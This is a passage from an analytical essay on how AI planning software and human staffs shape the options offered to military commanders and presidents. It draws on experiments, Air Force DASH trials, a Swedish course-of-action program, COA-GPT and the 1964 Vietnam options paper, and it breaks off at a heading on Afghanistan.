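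The researchers recruited 1,600 people online to play ten games each in which they fight a wildfire. The forest is a grid of 100 squares, some of them burning. Each turn, the player puts out one burning square. The remaining fires may then spread to healthy squares next to them, more easily where there are more trees. A fire that the player doesn't put out burns itself out after three turns. The score is the number of healthy squares left at the end.

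A neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games values every possible action. The system rescales these values so that the best action scores 1 and the worst 0. The best action is always permitted, and any other action is permitted if

score + small random boost ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how wide the choice is. Suppose five burning squares score 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.4 and 0, and ε is 0.1. The first two squares are always available. The third needs a boost of at least 0.02, which it gets about one time in 20. The last two are out. When ε is 1, the player can choose any burning square, and when it is 0, the player can usually choose only the machine's favourite.

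To set ε, the designers need to know how well people play at different values. The random boost ensures that average results change gradually with ε, so games played at one value help estimate results at nearby values. The tuning algorithm tests the middle of each half of the range, drops any stretch where people play clearly worse than in the best one, splits the remaining stretches in two and repeats.

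At the best setting, people's average reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing alone and 2.31% better than that of the machine playing alone. The reward is roughly the number of squares lost, with a minus sign, so the results are easier to read as losses:

| Who chose | Squares lost, if people alone lose 100 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 100 |
| Machine alone | 72 |
| People choosing within the machine's set | 70 |

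The machine playing alone would have achieved about 94% of the improvement. The people's contribution was small, though probably not due to chance.

A narrower menu can help because people and machines make different mistakes. Suppose five plans are worth 90, 80, 70, 20 and 10. A person chooses the best plan 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, for an average of 63. The machine can identify the two bad plans but cannot rank the other three, so on its own it picks one of the three at random and averages 80. If the machine removes the two bad plans and the person chooses among the rest in the same relative proportions, the average rises to about 84. The machine rules out the person's worst choices, and the person is better than the machine at choosing among the good plans.

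Letting people choose outside the machine's set of options can make the results worse. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) compared a strict system, which made people choose an image's label from the machine's set, with a lenient one that let them choose any label. People did better under the strict system. Under the lenient one, they consistently found the right label outside the set less often than they chose a wrong label when the right one was in the set. This is a serious argument against always giving a commander an open rule, at least where the machine is accurate and every question has a right answer.

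Straitouri and colleagues point out that a properly tuned system should do at least as well on average as either the person or the machine alone, because its possible settings include leaving the choice entirely to either one. Such a system can still make some individual decisions worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) examines cases in which people would have chosen correctly on their own but err because the system narrowed their options, and offers a way to keep the average rate of such harm below a chosen limit. An army might want a similar limit on how often its software leads commanders to choose a worse plan than they would have chosen alone, but to calculate one it would need past cases in which somebody knew the right answer.

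### A better score with less choice

These results do not show that a narrower menu preserves discretion. Everybody in the wildfire game had the same goal, and the researchers had trained the machine to pursue it. Suppose one player cares most about a village in the corner of the forest. The machine might leave out the squares that protect the village because it predicts that other squares would save more trees. That player's score could rise even though the player could no longer choose to save the village.

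Straitouri and colleagues describe ε as controlling the level of human agency. People did best in this game when ε was about 0.1, which took away most of their choice, whereas a value of 1 left them free to choose any fire. That may be a very good trade-off when everyone agrees on how to score the results, and a commander might accept it for routine tasks such as scheduling fuel trucks.

An experiment on discretion would have to give players different aims. Researchers could privately tell half of the players to save the village, then check whether they saved it more often than the others. If ε were 0, both groups would get nearly the same results, however good the scores were. The researchers could then try larger values of ε to find out how wide the menu has to be before the players' own aims affect the results.

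Unlike most menus, the game also showed players what the machine had ruled out, by keeping forbidden fires on the screen in a faded colour. A commander given three finished plans does not see the discarded ones. The fault-tree experiments found that people are bad at noticing such gaps, so a planning program that displayed its rejected plans in grey might help even if the commander could not select them.

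### Giving advice before or after people answer

Recent experiments mostly test advice on questions with a right answer, but they bear on whether people should work out their own options before seeing the machine's.

*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a randomised trial with clinicians diagnosing written cases. One group saw the AI's opinion first, and another assessed each case before consulting it. The average scores were:

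| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps. This is evidence against the view that experts should always commit to an answer before seeing the machine's.

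The AI in this trial was very good, though, and when a machine does better than the experts, anything that draws them towards its answer is likely to raise their scores. In the San Antonio case, the early suggestion was poor, and the pilots who had to sketch their own routes chose it least often. The better order may therefore depend on how often the machine is wrong and whether the expert can tell. The clinicians' scores also measure only how good their answers were, not how many options they considered.

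*Beyond AI advice* (Berger and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for keeping human and AI judgments separate. In its method, a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This did better than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis. Berger and colleagues attribute the result to people's limited ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

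Agreement between a person and an AI is stronger evidence that they are right when they judge independently. Suppose each gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right 64% of the time, both be wrong 4% of the time, and disagree the other 32%. If a second person, who is also right 80% of the time, settles the disagreements, about 90% of the final answers will be right, compared with 80% for any of the three alone. The gain shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes.

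Battle plans are harder to combine this way, because two planners will rarely write the same one. A staff could still apply the principle by having two officers write down their options for the bridge before opening the software's menu. They might list a fording that the software had dropped, and they could then compare their options with the menu and ask why it was left out. The clinicians' results suggest that this might not improve the average plan, but it would give the commander a chance to notice what is missing.

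A machine's advice can also change people's judgment without changing their accuracy. Imagine two analysts who each read 100 reports, half of which describe a real threat. The first catches 40 of the 50 threats and raises 10 false alarms. The second catches 45 and raises 15. Both are right 80 times, but the second is more inclined to see a threat. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured this inclination separately from the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. Its 290 British participants judged whether a theme was present. Some received the AI's recommendation, some received it and could also explore alternative interpretations, and others explored the evidence without a recommendation. The same measure would be useful in military experiments, since software could make commanders bolder without making them less accurate.

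Getting advice from several AIs differs from getting several options. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had people make 50 decisions with advice from one or more AIs. It counted someone as relying on a panel of AIs if they followed its majority, and it asked whether participants felt they had decided on their own initiative. If three programs recommend the same attack, a commander has more reason to approve it, and perhaps is under more pressure to do so, but has no alternative to consider. A single program that proposes three plans does give the commander a choice, even if all three plans are wrong about the enemy.

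### Automation bias and missing options

Critics of military AI often worry about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice and trust one's own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on cases from Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and American air defence, and warns that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors.

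Future officers may be less prone to it than other people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. The cadets had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

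In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures include many trials where the advice was correct and could not have misled anyone. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it. Training may not explain the whole difference between the groups, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

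Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate aversion to the AI's advice. The cadets' rates are based on 516 trials, close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with a cadet's first answer, where keeping that answer would not be a rejection of the advice.

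The cadets always knew both possible answers, friendly and hostile. An experiment of this kind can measure how people weigh a recommendation, but not the effect of a missing option. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an American online magazine on defence, contrasts automation bias, which it describes as "misweighting visible options", with systems that determine which options the commander sees.

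A fully alert commander who distrusts the machine can still suffer from the second problem. In the bridge example, the commander might question every casualty estimate, discover that one company has never forded a river in the dark, and reject the top-ranked plan. None of this would reveal that the software had never evaluated a plan that left a road open for the garrison. Distrust might prompt the commander to ask for more plans, but someone or something would still have to produce them.

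As a rough illustration, suppose the software starts with the five plans worth 90, 80, 70, 20 and 10. It drops the two bad plans but also drops the best one by mistake, leaving those worth 80 and 70. A commander who studies both and picks the better one gets 80, while one who picks carelessly averages 75. Careful study therefore adds 5 points on average, but the careful commander still gets 10 fewer than the missing plan would have given. With other values, careful study could make more difference than the missing plan, but even a careful commander can recover those 10 points only by looking beyond the plans the software offers.

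The two problems therefore need different remedies. Training and honest information about a system's reliability can help officers weigh its recommendations. A commander needs other sources of plans, and the time and authority to use them, to guard against missing options.

### Disputed goals and late results

Most of these experiments depend on a score that everyone accepts. Layton and colleagues' last case had no such score. The shortest way around a storm near Dallas was to the north, but the storm was drifting slowly in that direction. The southern route took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel, but ten of the 30 pilots chose it because they thought the extra safety was worth it. The researchers concluded that nobody could say objectively which pilots were right, and that designers should let users create their own alternatives.

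A system tuned to save fuel and time might have removed the southern route. Every pilot would then have taken a more efficient route, and the average score would have improved. The experimenters could have reported that offering fewer routes helped, although a third of the pilots would have lost the one they preferred. Competent commanders may also disagree about how many soldiers to risk for a bridge, or how much danger to accept for the people in the town, and experimenters who score their choices have to settle that disagreement before the experiment begins.

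Straitouri and colleagues could also test each setting of ε in 400 games and see each result immediately. A headquarters that planned one operation a week would need almost eight years to test a single setting that many times, and by then the software, the enemy and the commander would all have changed. Simulated battles would be much faster, but the designers would then be tuning the menu to produce results that count as good in the simulator.

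Results from real operations are often hard to interpret even when they arrive. A battalion may take a bridge in four hours and learn a month later that the attack turned the town against it. They also cover only the plan the commander approved, so a commander can use a program for years without learning how often it discarded a better one.

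## Wargames and trials of machine-generated courses of action

Wargame organisers can go back and try a plan that nobody chose. Clark and colleagues built this ability into the three wargames that CSBA ran to test mosaic warfare. A deterministic computer model calculated the results of each turn, so they could replay a turn with different forces and see what would have changed. Players also had to choose among exactly three plans that a program had written, which is the situation at issue in the agenda-setting argument.

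### Three wars in 2035

The games were set in 2035, with opponents of increasing strength. In the first, an American task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped the government fight off forces trying to overthrow it. In the second, it confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies, and had to rescue hostages, protect oil and gas facilities and recover nuclear material. In the third, it had to break up a network of radars, air defences and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya while enemy ships and submarines operated in the western Indian Ocean.

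Two American teams played each scenario with forces of roughly equal overall strength. The Traditional team commanded the kind of force the Pentagon currently plans to have, and wrote its own plans. The Mosaic team commanded many smaller units and used software. Its command cell set the strategy and divided the work among three planning cells, each with a third of the Mosaic units. The enemy followed a script instead of being played by a team, and the umpires decided whether the Americans' moves called for changes to the script.

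The planning software didn't exist yet, so CSBA used a simplified stand-in, the auction program described earlier. A planning cell that disliked all three of the program's plans could not write its own. It had to change its task orders and rerun the program. Clark and colleagues wanted to stop commanders from assembling their own forces and falling back on predictable habits.

This is an unusual argument for a closed rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel defended closed rules as a way to reward committees for developing expertise, whereas CSBA's rule stopped the person who had to approve an unfamiliar plan from changing it. The argument has some force, because a commander who edits every plan back into a textbook attack gains little from software that finds other kinds of attack. But the rule also blocks well-informed amendments, such as giving a different job to a company that has never forded a river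 in the dark.

Players could also influence the plans by changing the estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness, the priority of each task, the preference for manned or unmanned units, and the amount of reconnaissance in each force. By trying different settings, they learned how the program arrived at its proposals. A player who thought a plan too weak could be tempted to overstate the enemy in the hope of getting a larger force, but the program would then judge every plan against an estimate the player did not believe.

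### Accepting the program's plans

Clark and colleagues report that players tended to accept the proposed forces and tactics "without significant question or analysis". They attribute this to the stand-in program, which had no simulation behind it, described units in very simple terms, and could not provide answers when players asked how a proposed force would operate. This explanation is fair, but it leaves open how commanders would treat better software. More detail would give them more to question, but perhaps also more reason to trust the result.

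Players often questioned unfamiliar combinations of units and were inclined to break up a proposed force and use its parts elsewhere. This inclination suggests that they wanted to amend plans as well as choose among them, though Clark and colleagues expect better explanations to reduce it. Players had the strongest doubts about the plans that a human staff would have been least likely to offer, yet finding such plans is one of the main reasons for using software.

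Players could compare plans quickly using a "figure of merit", a single number that combined a force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well it met the criteria in the task orders. Teams focused on this number when choosing, although Clark and colleagues warn that it was not a true measure of the force's capability. If the number were a simple average, a plan that scored 90 for effectiveness and 50 for following the orders would tie with one that scored 70 on both, and the commander would not see the difference. A team that always chose the plan with the highest number would also gain nothing from having the other two.

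The Mosaic team did well with the program's plans. In the third game, both teams chose rapid attacks in several places at once, but only the Mosaic team achieved its objectives, which it did in two of the game's three phases. It suffered more losses than the Traditional team, but the platforms it lost cost less than a third as much. It also planned faster, partly because players regarded the program's proposals as "85 percent solutions" that needed only fine-tuning. The Traditional team spent so long on its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth.

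The software's contribution to the Mosaic team's results is hard to tell, because that team also had a different force, a different way of planning and more people in total. Clark and colleagues concede that the Traditional team might have planned faster with a simulation tool of its own. In the third game, the Traditional team narrowed the gap in the number of actions without any new software, largely because returning players left more decisions to subordinate units. The point of the Mosaic concept is to confuse the enemy, but the games could not test whether it would confuse a real one because the enemy in the games followed a script.

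The third game gives some support to the weak form of the agenda-setting thesis. The Mosaic team began with many risky attacks, then concentrated on the main missile sites, and then spread out again. The players made those decisions, which changed what the program proposed. The games provide much less evidence on whether the choice among the three plans mattered. Replaying turns with the rejected plans would have shown this, but Clark and colleagues report no such comparison.

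### Ten plans in eight seconds

The U.S. Air Force has since tested working software with serving personnel in a series of two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). For DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote tools that rank the weapons available for attacking a target. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, tried the tools in simulated battles. A battle manager explains in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that one attack may need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link.

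Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team that led the trial, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure, saying the software made recommendations 16 times as fast. At either speed, generating courses of action is no longer the slow part of planning.

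The volume of output matters for agenda-setting. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's official account, that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds per solution, a battle manager would need 50 minutes to review one tool's output for a single problem and almost 17 hours for all 20. Nobody will read them all, so the software has to rank them, and a solution ranked 200th will probably never be considered. According to Ohlund, the tools ranked solutions by the commander's intent and the changing situation. The commander's influence over the result therefore depends largely on how well the software turns that intent into a score.

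Officials described the quality of the plans differently. Henley said the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", while Claude said the plans weren't necessarily completely viable. His example, given in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. An error like this is easy to miss because the weapon suits the target and the aircraft can carry it.

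Both statements can be true. If people and software each get 30% of their plans wrong, a staff that writes three plans produces about one bad plan, and a program that writes 300 produces about 90. The error rate is the same, but whoever reviews the program's plans has many more bad ones to catch and didn't write any of them.

Software errors are also more likely to have a common cause. Henley reports that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%, so one fault was responsible for at least two thirds of that tool's failures. Shared faults reduce the protection that a menu of three plans provides. If each plan had an independent 30% chance of failing, all three would fail about 3% of the time. If one fault instead ruined all three plans for 30% of problems and none for the rest, having a choice would not help.

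### What "97% viable" measured

DASH-3, in September 2025, moved from matching weapons to writing fuller plans, such as rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged or protecting a disabled ship. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97%.

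The comparison favours the software in several ways. It sets the best of seven teams' tools against the human operators as a whole, and the Air Force did not publish rates for the other six tools alongside it. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*) that the company behind the best tool had prepared the data thoroughly, putting the figures into a common format, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form the software could use. The human operators received the same roughly 20 pages of briefing, but had to remember them under deliberate time pressure. Many of the problems were also outside their training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare.

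The result still has some value, because real operations also involve tired people, unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and software that retains every number in a briefing has a real advantage. But the 48% is a poor estimate of what an experienced staff would achieve on a familiar problem, and the 97% partly reflects work that people did before timing began.

The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that "viable" essentially meant a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. This mostly matches feasibility, one of the Army's five screening tests. It does not cover whether the result would be worth the risk or whether the plans differed from one another, so a tool that submitted ten copies of one viable plan would score 100%.

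The trial is also weak evidence that programmers had fixed the kind of fault Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A program could handle a closed airfield and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

The battle managers had more freedom than CSBA's players. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Someone who can revise part of a plan has much more discretion than someone who can only reject it. But they may still keep the basic idea, because changing the route in a finished plan is much easier than replacing an air attack with a blockade.

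### Three programs in a chain

In May 2026, the Air Force connected several tools in a larger trial called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes three steps. One program recommended possible effects on a target. Another ranked the weapons or other capabilities that could achieve each effect. The third added the support that each ranked pairing of effect and capability would need, such as refuelling or reconnaissance, to make a full course of action.

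DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) adds that a different industry team built the tool for each step. The design lets the government replace a poor tool without rebuilding the rest, but it divides agenda-setting among several companies. If the first tool fails to recommend jamming a radar, the second will not rank jammers and the third will not plan for them. Suppose each tool independently keeps a particular good option 90% of the time. The option then survives all three steps only 73% of the time, and a commander who notices that it is missing may not know which tool dropped it.

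Ohlund said the aim was to give the right commander the "highest quality menu of decisions". He compared the software to a staff officer who has no authority to order a cyber or space operation but prepares the options for a general who does. The comparison is apt, and an officer in that position has a good deal of power. A menu of high average quality may not give the general the most choice, since the quickest way to raise the average is to drop the unusual plans.

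The battle managers used some of the time they saved to do more work. Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking (a request for action against a target), and with the software completed five or six in that time, or roughly one every 8 to 12 minutes. A team could instead have completed one tasking and spent the remaining 40 minutes or more looking for alternatives. Taking on more taskings is probably the right choice in a busy battle, but it means that faster planning does not automatically give people more time to think about each choice.

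Another DASH trial followed in July 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes its tools as recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action quickly. A member of the Space Force led the crew. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that workload data suggested air and space operators face much the same problem of sorting large amounts of information under time pressure. Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the Air Force's research laboratory, said that well-designed software can free some of their attention. Freeing attention does not ensure that operators will use it to question the software's options.

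### How a Swedish program searches and prunes

The Air Force has kept the DASH companies anonymous, which makes it difficult for outsiders to study how their tools discard plans. The Swedish Defence Research Agency has published the workings of a simpler program. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, ask where a battalion should place its platoons to stop an enemy advancing west across Rådmansö, an area near the Swedish town of Norrtälje. They mark 14 places on the map where fighting could occur, which they call boxes. The program works as follows:

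1. It starts with 256 placements spread evenly across the possibilities and simulates the battle for each.
2. It picks a placement, with the best of the 256 being 256 times as likely to come up as the worst. It then either moves one platoon, usually to a nearby box, or mixes the placement with another good one. Occasionally it moves a platoon at random.
3. It simulates the new placement, adds it to the 256 and deletes the worst of the 257.
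4. It works in rounds of 12 new placements, and stops when 17 rounds in a row have added nothing to the best 40.

With ten platoons there are 14¹⁰, or about 289 billion, possible placements. The program examines about 4,500 of them, in seven or eight minutes. Platoons of the same type are interchangeable in the simulation, so with eight infantry platoons and two tank platoons, only about 21 million placements are distinct. The program still skips more than 99.9% of these. It may well find good plans anyway, because it keeps improving the best ones it has tried, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

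The score for each placement is

enemy strength left + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses

and lower is better. Destroying one more unit of enemy strength improves the score by 1.1, since it reduces the first term by 1 and the last by 0.1. Losing one unit of the battalion's own strength worsens it by 0.2. The program will therefore accept up to 5.5 units of its own losses to destroy one more unit of the enemy. Schubert and colleagues chose these weights because they wanted to stop a breakthrough first and limit losses second. A commander who needs the battalion again tomorrow might choose quite different ones, and would then get a different menu from the same search.

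The simulation also limits which plans can do well. The enemy platoons follow fixed routes taken from a 2003 demonstration and don't react to what the defenders do. The program ignores terrain and weather when it calculates the outcomes of battles. A plan to lure the enemy onto a bad road, for example, would earn no credit for the deception.

Schubert and colleagues recognise the problem of discretion more clearly than most designers. They point out that a system which shows only its best plan leaves the commander to accept or reject it, and that the commander may end up ignoring the system altogether. Showing several of the best plans may not help much, because many of them look alike. Their program therefore sorts similar plans into groups and shows the best plan in each. It measures the difference between two plans as

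1 − (1 − share of platoons in different boxes) × (1 − score gap ÷ largest score gap)

Identical plans have a difference of 0. If two of seven platoons are in different boxes and the score gap is a tenth of the largest gap, the difference is 1 − (5/7 × 0.9), or about 0.36. This puts a number on the Army's "distinguishable" test, but it covers only where platoons go and how well the plans score, so two plans that differed mainly in the danger to a village would be rated nearly the same.

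With seven platoons, the program found 51 groups of plans, but only two groups contained any plan that stopped the enemy. If the commander saw the best plan from each of the top three groups, at least one of those plans would fail. With ten platoons there were 44 groups, and more of them contained winning plans. Some of the software's apparent control over a commander therefore comes from a shortage of good options, which a weak battalion would face whoever wrote the plans.

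Grouping can put lower-scoring plans on the menu, but the earlier calculation for similar plans showed that variety can be worth some loss of score. The researchers did not test the grouping with commanders, and they list how the system and the decision-maker interact as an open question.

### A language model that writes plans

Language models can write a plan without searching through thousands of candidates. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), an early attempt at this from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, gave GPT-4 Turbo short extracts from Army doctrine and a description of the mission, terrain and forces on each side. It told the model that each plan must be feasible, acceptable, suitable and significantly different from the others. The model returned a plan in seconds, but because it wrote only that plan, it left no list of rejected candidates for anyone to inspect.

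The format of the answer ruled out many plans. Each of the 16 friendly units received one of two commands, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. In the tests, units followed their first command until the battle ended. An officer might send a scout ahead and choose a bridge based on what it found, but the model could not express such a plan.

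Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. For each version of the system, they generated five plans and simulated each plan ten times. The best version, which used human feedback, scored on average 3.4% below a human expert. It also lost more friendly units than the expert, perhaps because the expert could change orders throughout the battle.

The spread in the plans' scores gives an indirect measure of their variety. Goecks and Waytowich attribute this spread to differences among the plans, since the game involves little chance, and it shrank after human feedback. But five plans is a small sample, and two very different plans can earn the same score. The shrinkage is also unsurprising, because every plan received the same two corrections, including an order for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. When a commander corrects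 several plans in the same way, the plans become more alike as well as closer to what the commander wants.

In the COA-GPT tests, the researchers asked for a single plan each time, so they did not test the instruction to make the plans differ. The scores are mainly of historical interest because modern models are far more capable, but the method still does not establish whether a model told to produce distinct plans has done so.

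### Whether machines widen the menu

The best argument for planning software is that human staffs already give commanders a narrow range of options, so software could improve on them without being brilliant. Brender complains that staffs pad out one serious plan with two throwaways, and officers who attended the same schools tend to think of the same things. Even the three plans that people wrote in DASH-2 may have offered less choice than it seems. If only 48% of them were viable, as in DASH-3, a commander would have had one or two workable plans.

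Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft. The exercise made him consider that a satellite might do the job without putting the aircraft in danger. He valued the software for suggesting options "you wouldn't have otherwise thought of", but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A battle manager in that position gains an option but has to rely on the software's assessment of it, so the software's real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, grows as it offers more options.

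Producing more plans is different from producing more kinds of plan. Ecologists have a similar problem when one species makes up most of a forest, and one of their measures works here too. Take the chance that two plans drawn at random (with replacement) share the same basic idea, and divide 1 by it. The result is the effective number of ideas. Some invented cases show how little the raw count reveals:

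| Plans generated | Basic ideas | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by a staff | 3, one plan each | 3.0 |
| 300 by software | 2, with 280 and 20 plans | 1.1 |
| 300 by software | 10, with 30 plans each | 10.0 |

The Air Force's published figures for DASH cover the number of plans and their viability but do not measure variety in this way, so its 6,000 solutions could resemble either of the last two rows. Even ten ideas would not guarantee a varied menu, because the three highest-scoring plans could all be versions of the same idea. Unlike a simple ranking, the Swedish program's grouping addresses this problem.

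Some evidence also suggests that software can miss what its users miss. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an exercise at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025 in which students used GPT-4o to help them propose a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students left Taiwan out of their proposals, and the model did not mention it either. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned Taiwan. However, the students' final policy was much less aggressive than the model's first recommendation.

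Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative models are incapable of the reasoning needed to raise a point like this. One exercise with one model cannot establish that, and they acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. A simpler explanation is that the model started from the same documents as the students. If planners read "seize" as "fight for" and pass that reading on to a program, they may get more ways to fight. Asking a second model to list the assumptions in the mission statement before anyone generates plans might improve the range of options more than generating another 1,000 candidates.

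A machine's first plan can also narrow what people look for. In another War College wargame that month, a team asked the model for a plan, and the one it produced ignored resource limits. The players took 30 minutes to notice, and one then defended the plan on the grounds that "the machine said it was okay". As with Layton's pilots, an early suggestion seems to have shaped how the team saw the problem. This was a single team, but the incident shows how a tool that could generate many options might lead people to consider fewer.

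Software probably widens the pool of workable plans, at least where its designers have supplied good data and represented the relevant kinds of action. There is much weaker evidence that it widens the range of options a commander sees. A fairly inexpensive trial could test this. Several staffs and several programs would each submit three plans for the same missions. Officers who did not know where the plans came from would discard the unworkable ones and count the different ideas among the rest. The organisers could then show the rejected plans to experienced commanders and ask how often they would have preferred one of those.

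## Presidents and the options their staffs gave them

For some presidential decisions, archives and memoirs record which options a staff discarded and how the president responded to the rest. Presidents mostly choose between policies, such as escalating a war or leaving it, and they usually have days or weeks to decide. They also have more power than any battalion commander to demand another option, so if a staff can limit a president's choices, it could presumably limit a commander's too.

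### Always Option Two

Henry Kissinger was Richard Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state. In *Crisis and Confrontation*, an extract from his memoirs, he complains that government departments work out the one policy they prefer and resist offering alternatives. If a president insists on options, he writes, the department puts its favourite between two absurd ones, so a president who knew nothing could keep the departments happy by always picking Option Two.

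Kissinger thought a single agreed recommendation, which he associated with Eisenhower's formal procedures, was no better. A president could occasionally reject it, but he would then have no workable alternative. Kissinger had met the setter model's fallback problem in practice.

Kissinger was hardly a neutral witness, since he held the same power that he criticised the departments for having. According to The Harvard Crimson, the White House collected each agency's recommendations under Nixon's "options" system, and Kissinger and his staff screened them before Nixon saw them.

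### Vietnam, November 1964

On 1 November 1964, Viet Cong guerrillas shelled the American airbase at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam and killed four Americans. Lyndon Johnson, two days from an election, chose not to retaliate and had a working group review the whole policy. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, chaired it. The State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7* names him and John McNaughton of the Defense Department as the drafters of the options paper. They offered three:

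- Option A: carry on as before, with reprisals for major attacks.
- Option B: attack North Vietnam hard and with growing intensity, without making negotiation an immediate aim.
- Option C: raise the pressure on the North slowly, in order to bring about negotiations.

None of the three options offered a way out of the war. A paper from October, described in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, had listed five options, three of which involved negotiation. The working group's early drafts included two fallback positions, one a compromise and the other close to a justification for withdrawal. Vice Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), insisted there was no alternative to holding South Vietnam, and the group played both positions down. According to the Pentagon Papers' *Military Pressures Against NVN*, part of the Defense Department's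 secret history of the war, the two positions were never developed.

The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* shows that one of the three options presented to President Johnson changed during a briefing on 19 November. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told Johnson that the first option was a negotiated settlement on any terms obtainable. When Johnson asked to hear the three again, William Bundy listed them as A, B and C, with "continue as at present" in place of the settlement. The minutes record no comment on the difference. McGeorge Bundy, William's brother and the national security adviser, said that George Ball, who was writing the case for negotiation and withdrawal, had made no progress because he had been busy with other assignments. McGeorge Bundy also warned that the planners were drifting towards C and would continue unless Johnson objected.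 Johnson asked only that the military take part in the decision.

By the end of the month the three options had become more alike. Option A now included some low-level pressure on the North, and C was now so much tougher that one State Department planner complained it was little different from B. Johnson's senior advisers then combined parts of A and C into a single recommendation for about a month of slightly increased pressure, followed by gradually escalating air strikes once the South Vietnamese government had improved. On 1 December, Johnson approved the first phase and accepted the second in principle.

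The Pentagon Papers seem to overstate slightly in concluding that this bargaining among advisers left the president no real choice. Johnson's own policy, set in March 1964, was to preserve an independent, non-communist South Vietnam, and the staff dropped withdrawal largely because it conflicted with that aim. The Pentagon Papers also say the White House was probably giving the group some guidance. The administration kept control of timing, too. It refused the reprisals that the ambassador and the Joint Chiefs wanted after a bomb killed two Americans in Saigon on Christmas Eve.

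Ball did argue to Johnson for withdrawal in the summer of 1965, but Johnson sent more troops. By then the United States was bombing the North and had soldiers fighting in the South, so his refusal is only weak evidence of what he would have done with the same option the previous November.

### Afghanistan, 2009

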